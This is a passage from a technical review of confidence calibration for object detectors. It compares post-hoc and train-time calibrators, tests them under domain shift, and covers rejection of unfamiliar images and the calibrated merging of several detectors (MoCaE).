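| Uncalibrated | 12.7 | 27.1 | 57.3 | 20.3 | 26.0 | 57.2 |
| TCD | 13.0 | 26.7 | 57.6 | 16.8 | 31.7 | 59.2 |
| BPC | 12.4 | 25.5 | 57.7 | 23.8 | 31.8 | 64.9 |
| Cal-DETR | 11.6 | 24.6 | 56.2 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
| Temperature scaling | 12.5 | 23.1 | 57.3 | 20.9 | 26.3 | 57.2 |
| Platt scaling | 9.6 | 23.5 | 57.3 | 9.6 | 23.3 | 57.2 |
| Isotonic regression | 7.7 | 23.1 | 57.2 | 9.0 | 23.7 | 56.8 |

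Isotonic regression has the lowest LaECE0 on both datasets. On Cityscapes, it beats Platt scaling by only 0.6 points on 250 images, too small a difference to show which is better. The differences in LaACE0 are smaller because of the scatter that no score-based calibrator can remove. On COCO, temperature scaling and isotonic regression have the same LaACE0.

An engineer could also apply isotonic regression to the output of Cal-DETR, which keeps its small lead in accuracy on COCO, but the group did not report that combination.

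The temperature scaling in the table uses the right images but one temperature for all classes and no calibration threshold. Adding that threshold and a separate temperature for each class lowered LaECE0 to 10.6% on COCO and 12.7% on Cityscapes. Platt scaling's shift parameter lowered it further, to 9.6% on both datasets. On Cityscapes, about 8 of the 11 points between temperature scaling and Platt scaling came from how the group prepared the data, and only about 3 from the better formula.

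The train-time methods were at a disadvantage here too, because their designers had aimed at D-ECE, not LaECE0. The group therefore also fitted its calibrators to the older measures. For D-ECE they pooled all classes, kept detections scoring above 0.30, and used 1 for true positives and 0 for false positives as targets. These are the COCO results at that threshold:

| Method | D-ECE (%) | LaECE (%) |
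|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 12.8 | 13.2 |
| Cal-DETR | 8.7 | 12.9 |
| Platt scaling fitted for D-ECE | 0.9 | 16.3 |
| Isotonic regression fitted for D-ECE | 1.3 | 15.7 |
| Platt scaling fitted for LaECE | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Isotonic regression fitted for LaECE | 10.2 | 8.9 |

The post-hoc methods clearly beat Cal-DETR on D-ECE, the measure Cal-DETR was meant to improve. This is stronger evidence for the post-hoc methods than their lead on LaECE0.

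A calibrator helps most on the measure it was fitted for and can make another worse. Both versions fitted for D-ECE had a higher LaECE than the uncalibrated detector. On Cityscapes, isotonic regression fitted for LaECE reduced it from 20.8% to 10.4% but raised D-ECE from 3.2% to 14.2%. The measures conflict because D-ECE compares the score with precision, while LaECE compares it with precision multiplied by IoU, and the two are equal only if the boxes are perfect. The engineer therefore has to decide which quantity the score should represent before fitting a calibrator.

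The corrections also worked on other detectors. Kuzucu and colleagues calibrated 14 of them on COCO, from Faster R-CNN to the most accurate public models of the time. Before calibration, LaECE0 ranged from 10.6% to 34.4%, with UP-DETR the worst. Isotonic regression reduced the range to 6.7–8.9%, with UP-DETR at 8.2%, and Platt scaling reduced it to 8.6–10.7%. Neither method changed LRP by more than 0.1 points. Because the detectors differ so little in LaECE0 after calibration, a team can choose one for its accuracy and calibrate its scores afterwards.

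Co-DETR had the lowest calibration error, at 6.7%. When any overlap counted as a match, it found 77.3% of the objects, 89.9% of its detections matched an object, and the matched boxes had a mean IoU of 0.81. Its corrected scores still differed from the IoU of the individual box by 0.19 on average.

### When the images change

A calibrator learns how scores relate to performance on one set of images, and that relation may not hold on another. Kuzucu and colleagues first tested this with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, each at three strengths. On the damaged COCO images, isotonic regression had a LaECE0 of 10.7%, against 14.6% with no calibration and 13.8% for Cal-DETR. On Cityscapes images with simulated fog, it had a LaECE0 of 10.0%, against 18.5% with no calibration and 20.0% for Cal-DETR.

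Calibration was harder on Obj45K, which contains 45,000 Objects365 images with the same classes as COCO but from a different source. Isotonic regression gave an LaECE0 of 17.2%, slightly worse than the 16.4% with no calibration, although it reduced LaACE0 from 35.8% to 33.3%. The group calls this an expected drawback of fitting only on images like the training set. Train-time calibration did not solve the problem either. Cal-DETR had the highest LaECE0 of all the methods, at 18.8%, and the best of the others, TCD, was about level with no calibration at 16.3%.

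Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, ran an independent test on detectors that place three-dimensional boxes around road users, one working from cameras and one from laser scans. They fitted calibrators on 40% of the validation scenes of nuScenes, a driving dataset, and tested them on the rest and on corrupted versions of the data. They counted a detection as correct if its centre was close enough to the object's centre, so their figures are not comparable with those above. These are their D-ECE results in percent:

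| Calibration | Camera, normal | Camera, corrupted | Laser, normal | Laser, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Isotonic, one for all classes | 7.5 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Isotonic, one per class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |

With a single calibrator for all classes, the camera detector's calibration error returns close to the uncalibrated level under corruption, as Beemelmanns and colleagues write of post-hoc methods in general. With one calibrator per class, as in the Five AI procedure, the error also rises under corruption, but only to little more than half the uncalibrated figure for the camera and a third for the laser scanner. Cal-DETR didn't help either detector on normal data, though its designers built it for two-dimensional boxes. Isotonic regression had no consistent advantage over Platt scaling in this test.

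Their own method gives the calibrator both the score and a measure of how closely the detector's internal description of an object resembles those of correctly detected objects in the training data. The calibrator then adjusts for unfamiliar objects. This reduced the camera detector's D-ECE under corruption only from 7.4% to 7.2%. It helped more when they trained and calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore, where the error fell from 5.1% to 3.6%. The more accurate way of measuring familiarity added about 9 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, and a simpler one with nearly the same results took 0.6 milliseconds.

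### Rare classes and missing labels

Fitting a separate calibrator for each class works only if each class has enough examples. LVIS, a dataset with over 1,000 classes, includes some with only one object in the validation set. Isotonic regression lowered the LaECE0 of three detectors on LVIS from 25.0–26.4% to 16.8–17.4%, averaged over the 935 classes in the test half. This is still about twice the error on COCO. Kuzucu and colleagues suggest further research on rare classes.

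The labels are another weak point. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators label four standard datasets again, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. Expert checks of image samples suggested that the original labels miss 13.1% of visible objects in COCO and 11.1% in Cityscapes. Many of the missed objects were small, partly hidden or close together, and some belonged to groups that COCO marks with one box. The new annotation also showed badly placed boxes, equal in number to 21% of COCO's original labels under the looser of two criteria.

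These include the validation images on which the Five AI group fitted and tested its calibrators. If a detector finds a bird that the annotators missed, the procedure gives the detection a target of 0, and the calibrator learns to lower such scores. The test half has the same gaps, so LaECE0 could be low there despite this mistake. Penquitt and colleagues did not measure how much this distorts calibration. They used isotonic regression for detectors that score each class independently, then compared the predictions with the spread of the annotators' answers. The predictions remained far from the human answers even for correctly located objects.

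### Regions without detections

A calibrator can correct only the scores a detector gives, but a planner also needs the probability that the road is clear where the detector reports nothing. Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, tried to obtain that probability from two detectors, Faster R-CNN and CenterNet, by multiplying the probabilities that each location in a region holds no object. For random regions of 1,000 pixels in Cityscapes images, the calibration error was 0.9915 on a scale where 1 is the worst possible.

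The multiplication treats neighbouring locations as independent, so the result depends heavily on the size of the region. If every pixel is empty with probability 0.999, the calculated probability that the whole region is empty is 0.37 for 1,000 pixels and 0.14 for 2,000 pixels, even if both regions show the same stretch of bare asphalt.

Temperature scaling reduced the error from 0.9915 to 0.5435, about what one would expect from a method that can't move a probability near 0 past 0.5. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.0023, but only for regions of the size used for fitting. At other sizes the error was roughly as high as before calibration. Over 99% of the regions were empty, while the detectors put the probability of this near 0. Even the 0.0023 is therefore less impressive than it looks, because a calibrator could nearly eliminate the error by assigning 0.99 to every region, which would not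 help a planner tell a clear region from a blocked one.

Riedlinger and colleagues instead trained a network to estimate the density of object centres across the image, which gives the probability that a region of any size is empty. Its error stayed below 0.02 for regions from 250 to 10,000 pixels when "empty" meant containing no object's centre, but was between 0.05 and 0.12 when it meant touching no object's box, which matters more for driving. The network was also a weaker detector than Faster R-CNN, with an AP of 49 to 55, depending on the version, against 59.

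## Rejecting unfamiliar images and merging several detectors

A calibrator learns from images that contain the objects its detector was trained to find, but a camera may also capture images without them. Oksuz and colleagues gave a Faster R-CNN trained on driving photographs an everyday picture with no road users, and it detected a vehicle with confidence 0.84. Every box in such a picture is wrong, so correcting that score would not solve the problem. The self-aware detector in their 2023 paper therefore has to accept or reject each image as a whole.

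### Judging the image, not the detection

An out-of-distribution image contains none of the object classes the detector learned to find. Earlier researchers tried to separate familiar *detections* from unfamiliar ones. They counted every detection in an out-of-distribution image as unfamiliar and every detection in an ordinary test image as familiar.

Oksuz and colleagues object that this can label the same thing in two ways. In an existing test, they found a flag in both a familiar image and an unfamiliar one, although "flag" was not among the classes. A box on the flag counts as familiar in the first image and unfamiliar in the second. Flags were new to the detector only if none appeared in the background of its training photographs, and nobody can check that without labelling every pixel of them. Whole images are easier to sort, since an image either contains a known class or doesn't.

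Their uncertainty score for an image $X$ uses only its three most confident detections, with scores $p_{(1)}$, $p_{(2)}$ and $p_{(3)}$:

$$G(X) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\bigl(1-p_{(k)}\bigr)$$

The detector rejects the image if its uncertainty, $G(X)$, is above a cut-off. A street scene whose best detections score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 has an uncertainty of 0.10. If the false vehicle at 0.84 appears with two other boxes that score 0.20 and 0.10, the uncertainty is 0.62, so one confident mistake doesn't necessarily get an image accepted.

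These are the detector's original scores. The self-aware detector applies its calibrators, a linear regression for each class, only after it has accepted an image. A badly calibrated detector can therefore still reject images well, as long as it gives higher scores on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones.

The group compared this rule with others by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image has a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. For Faster R-CNN on everyday images, using the top three detections gave 94.1%, the single most confident one 93.8%, and the average over all detections 84.1%. Summing the uncertainties instead of averaging them gave only 20.9%. A sum grows with the number of boxes, and this detector probably reports more boxes on familiar images.

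More elaborate measures did not help. Two versions of Faster R-CNN that also estimate the uncertainty of their box coordinates reached at most 87.7% with those estimates, compared with 94.1% with the plain scores. The group's explanation is that a detector's classifier is trained on far more background boxes than objects, perhaps 1,000 times as many, and so learns not to be too confident about things outside its classes.

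### Setting the cut-off without unfamiliar images

An engineer would ideally choose the cut-off using both familiar and unfamiliar images, but an ordinary validation set has only familiar ones. Oksuz and colleagues made substitutes for unfamiliar images by blacking out every labelled object in the validation images, then chose the cut-off that best separated the originals from the blacked-out copies.

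They measured the separation by Balanced Accuracy (BA). The paper's main text defines it as the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and the false positive rate, which must be a slip, because a detector would then gain by accepting more unfamiliar images. The published numbers fit the true *negative* rate instead:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TPR}\times\mathrm{TNR}}{\mathrm{TPR}+\mathrm{TNR}}$$

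TPR is the share of familiar images the detector accepts, and TNR is the share of unfamiliar images it rejects. The everyday Faster R-CNN accepts 94.7% of familiar images and rejects 81.6% of unfamiliar ones, and their harmonic mean, the BA, is 87.7%, as reported. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its inputs, so a detector that accepts everything has a TNR of 0 and a BA of 0.

A simpler rule, which sets the cut-off so that 95% of the validation images pass, gave the same detector a BA of 83.2%. For the driving version of Faster R-CNN, blacking out objects raised BA from 80.9% to 91.0%.

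### Tests on 155,000 images

The group built one test for everyday scenes and one for driving. In the everyday test, detectors trained on COCO had to accept the 45,000 images of Obj45K. In the driving test, detectors trained on nuImages to find pedestrians, vehicles and bicycles had to accept 45,000 images from BDD100K. In both tests, the detectors had to reject the same 110,000 unfamiliar images: 46,470 of house numbers, 28,768 of wildlife, and 35,190 from Objects365 that show none of the known classes. Earlier studies had typically used 1,000 to 2,000 unfamiliar images.

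The group also made three damaged copies of every familiar image. A detector had to accept the two milder copies but could reject the worst one without penalty, since its damage may hide the objects completely.

These are the AUROC results in percent:

| Detector | All unfamiliar images | Objects365 | Wildlife | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday: Faster R-CNN | 94.1 | 83.7 | 97.6 | 99.8 |
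| Everyday: RS R-CNN | 94.8 | 85.6 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| Everyday: ATSS | 94.2 | 84.5 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| Everyday: Deformable DETR | 94.7 | 85.7 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Driving: Faster R-CNN | 97.3 | 95.2 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| Driving: ATSS | 97.6 | 95.0 | 97.3 | 99.7 |

The overall figures overstate how well the everyday detectors reject unfamiliar images, because 42% of those images are house numbers, which are very easy to tell apart from COCO photographs. The Objects365 images are a harder test because they come from the same collection as the familiar ones and differ mainly in the objects they show. On these images, the everyday detectors get about one comparison in six or seven wrong. The driving detectors do better, but many of those images show food, household objects or animals, which look very different from a street.

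Neither test includes ordinary roads with little on them, which might cause a self-driving car the most trouble. Suppose a lone car scores 0.95 and the next two boxes score 0.10 and 0.05. The uncertainty is 0.63, slightly higher than for the picture with the false vehicle, and an empty road would usually score higher still. The familiar images all contained at least one object, and the driving ones averaged about 12, so we can learn little about quiet roads from the results. A street with ten cars and a fallen tree counts as familiar by definition, even if the detector's training images included no fallen trees.

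### One score for the whole task

Oksuz and colleagues combined everything they wanted from a self-aware detector into one figure, Detection Awareness Quality (DAQ). It starts from the quality of the detections on familiar images, which they call IDQ, for in-distribution quality:

$$\mathrm{IDQ} = \frac{2\,(1-\mathrm{LRP})(1-\mathrm{LaECE})}{(1-\mathrm{LRP})+(1-\mathrm{LaECE})}$$

The same formula on the damaged copies gives $\mathrm{IDQ}_T$. If the detector rejects a familiar image, all the objects in it count as missed. DAQ is the harmonic mean of the three parts:

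$$\mathrm{DAQ} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\mathrm{BA}}+\dfrac{1}{\mathrm{IDQ}}+\dfrac{1}{\mathrm{IDQ}_T}}$$

For Deformable DETR this is 3 / (1/88.9 + 1/41.7 + 1/29.6) = 43.5%, the best everyday result. All figures below are percentages, and higher is better.

| Detector | Familiar accepted | Unfamiliar rejected | BA | IDQ | IDQ on damaged images | DAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday: Faster R-CNN | 94.7 | 81.6 | 87.7 | 38.5 | 26.2 | 39.7 |
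| Everyday: RS R-CNN | 92.8 | 85.3 | 88.9 | 39.7 | 27.5 | 41.2 |
| Everyday: ATSS | 93.1 | 83.0 | 87.8 | 39.7 | 27.8 | 41.4 |
| Everyday: Deformable DETR | 90.0 | 87.8 | 88.9 | 41.7 | 29.6 | 43.5 |
| Driving: Faster R-CNN | 94.1 | 88.2 | 91.0 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 43.0 |
| Driving: ATSS | 95.9 | 77.6 | 85.8 | 43.5 | 30.8 | 44.7 |

These scores are low mainly because the detectors are inaccurate. If Deformable DETR accepted or rejected every image correctly and nothing else changed, its DAQ would rise only to 44.3%, and perfect calibration as well would bring it to 45.7%. Its LRP was 55.9% on the COCO validation images, 72.3% on Obj45K and 81.9% on its damaged copies. The detector had already lost much of its accuracy to domain shift, the change from one collection of images to another, before anyone added noise or fog.

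This makes DAQ a poor guide to rejection. Of the two driving detectors, ATSS has the higher DAQ, although it accepts 22.4% of the unfamiliar images and Faster R-CNN accepts only 11.8%. ATSS also has a slightly higher AUROC, so it ranks the images at least as well. The problem is its cut-off, which was set using blacked-out images that were evidently a worse substitute for unfamiliar ones with ATSS than with Faster R-CNN.

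Calibration does affect DAQ when the errors are large. Calibrating the badly overconfident everyday Faster R-CNN with linear regression raised its DAQ from 36.5% to 39.1%, while the better cut-off added only 0.6 points. Training the same detector for 36 passes instead of 12 improved its AP but left DAQ almost unchanged (38.4% against 38.5%), because its calibration got worse. The group concluded that anyone deploying such detectors where safety matters should take extra care.

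### Why merged detectors can be no better than one

Confidence scores matter even more when several detectors process the same image. The obvious way to merge their detections is to pool them and let NMS remove the duplicates, but NMS then usually keeps the most confident detector's boxes, whether or not they are better.

In *MoCaE*, Oksuz and colleagues tried this with RS R-CNN, ATSS and PAA, which alone reach 42.4, 43.1 and 43.2 AP on 2,500 COCO images. RS R-CNN is the least accurate, but its confidence scores are much too high, with a calibration error of 36.5% against 5.0% for ATSS and 11.2% for PAA. It supplied 96.5% of the merged detections. Merging reached 43.4 AP, only 0.2 more than PAA alone, and required running all three detectors.

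To fix this, they fit one isotonic regression per detector, with IoU as the target, and correct the scores before pooling. A box that scores 0.9 from RS R-CNN can then be compared with a box that scores 0.6 from ATSS, because each corrected score estimates how well the box fits. About 500 labelled images are enough. Oksuz and colleagues report, in figures published with the group's code, that RS R-CNN has an error of 3.19% after calibration on 500 images and 3.15% after 2,500. Calibration reduced the error in the worst bin much less, from 45% to 37%.

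Each of these calibrators covers all classes together, unlike those in the group's other two papers. Separate isotonic calibrators for each class gave lower calibration errors but reduced each detector's AP by 0.6 to 0.8. Isotonic regression creates tied scores, and a calibrator fitted to only a few examples can create many. For merging, the order of the boxes matters more than a small further reduction in calibration error.

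The group also improved the merging step. Soft NMS lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. Score Voting then moves each surviving box to a weighted average of the boxes around it, so that several detectors can contribute to one position. These are the AP results:

| Merged detectors | Uncalibrated | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| RS R-CNN and ATSS | 42.4 | 44.1 |
| RS R-CNN and PAA | 43.4 | 44.0 |
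| ATSS and PAA | 43.3 | 44.4 |
| All three | 43.4 | 44.7 |
| All three, with Soft NMS and Score Voting | 44.4 | 45.5 |

Without calibration, adding ATSS to RS R-CNN gained nothing, and the pair did worse than ATSS alone. Calibration improved every combination. Of the total rise from 43.4 to 45.5 AP, 1.0 came from the better merging step, even with uncalibrated scores, and calibration added the other 1.1.

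Engineers can also calibrate earlier, before each detector removes its own duplicates. This gave 44.5 AP instead of 44.7 with plain NMS, but it speeds up NMS for PAA, which normally passes it about 45,000 boxes per image. With calibrated scores, far more of these boxes fall below the usual background cut-off. About 2,000 remain, which cuts NMS time from 29.2 milliseconds to 0.8 on an older graphics card.

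### Different detectors or copies of one

The standard alternative is a *deep ensemble*, which combines several copies of one model trained separately from different random starting points. In the 2023 version of *MoCaE*, five copies of PAA reached 45.0 AP, five of ATSS 44.6, and five of RS R-CNN 44.5. Merging the three calibrated detectors gave 45.5, and merging only ATSS and PAA gave 44.8. The group's explanation is that copies of one detector make similar mistakes, while different detectors can make up for each other's.

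The margin over PAA is only half a point, and one of the ensemble figures is uncertain. The published code gives 43.4 for the five copies of RS R-CNN, 1.1 less than in the 2023 version, but both give the same figure for the calibrated mixture. The lower number would make the case for calibration look stronger, but it may come from a simpler merging step.

### Other tasks and stronger detectors

The same problem appeared on LVIS, where the task was to outline each object pixel by pixel. Oksuz and colleagues merged three versions of the detector Mask R-CNN, the best of which had an AP of 25.4. Without calibration, the mixture had an AP of only 25.2. Its results on rare, common and frequent classes were identical to those of the version trained with the same ranking-based loss as RS R-CNN, which suggests that this version's detections had again dominated the mixture. Calibration raised the mixture's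 AP to 27.7 overall and to 18.2 on rare classes, where the best single model had 16.5.

On DOTA, a set of aerial photographs with rotated boxes, they merged two detectors that scored 81.32 and 81.85 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Merging them uncalibrated gave 80.60, worse than either alone, while calibrating them first gave 82.62, a record at the time. The gain came mostly from classes that were difficult for both detectors. For roundabouts, AP was 71.35 with the better detector, 65.92 with the uncalibrated mixture and 74.12 with the calibrated one.

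Stronger detectors also benefited, though the gain was smaller for the strongest ones. YOLOv7, QueryInst and DyHead each scored between 55.5 and 56.6 AP on COCO's test-dev set, whose labels are not public. Merging them gave 57.6 AP without calibration and 59.0 with it. When Kuzucu and colleagues later tried some of the strongest detectors available, AP rose only from 64.5 to 65.0.

In the 2024 journal version, Oksuz and colleagues report 65.1 AP on test-dev and call it state of the art, although Co-DETR's developers had already reported 66.0 on the same set. The result is still evidence that calibrated merging can improve very accurate detectors, but the improvement at that level is small for the extra computation.

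### The cost, and learning which detector to trust

Running three detectors takes roughly three times the computation of running one. Oksuz and colleagues point out that the delay is negligible if each detector has its own graphics processor, which is easier to arrange in a data centre than in a car. They also accept that their calibration is imperfect. PAA is the most accurate of the three detectors, but after calibration it supplied only 25.6% of the merged detections, the smallest share.

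The idea of calibrating detectors before merging them is older than *MoCaE*. *Detect2Rank* (2014) calibrated scores before merging in its experiments, because scores from separately trained detectors are not necessarily compatible. *Probabilistic Ranking-Aware Ensembles for Enhanced Object Detections* (2021) proves that sorting boxes by their real chance of matching an object gives a higher expected AP, and it adjusts each detector's scores on a shared validation set. Its method estimates whether a box matches an object, whereas *MoCaE* estimates how well the box fits, which is closer to what NMS needs.

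A calibrator of this kind has no information about the scene, so it corrects an ATSS score of 0.8 the same way at noon and at midnight, even if ATSS is much worse at night. *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts* (2026) instead uses a gating network that learns how much weight to give each detector, depending on the kind of image. This network could give more weight to one detector by day and another by night, but it needs training data from both conditions and might weight the detectors badly in a third. It would also normally need retraining when a team adds a detector, whereas *MoCaE* needs only one more calibrator and about 500 labelled images.
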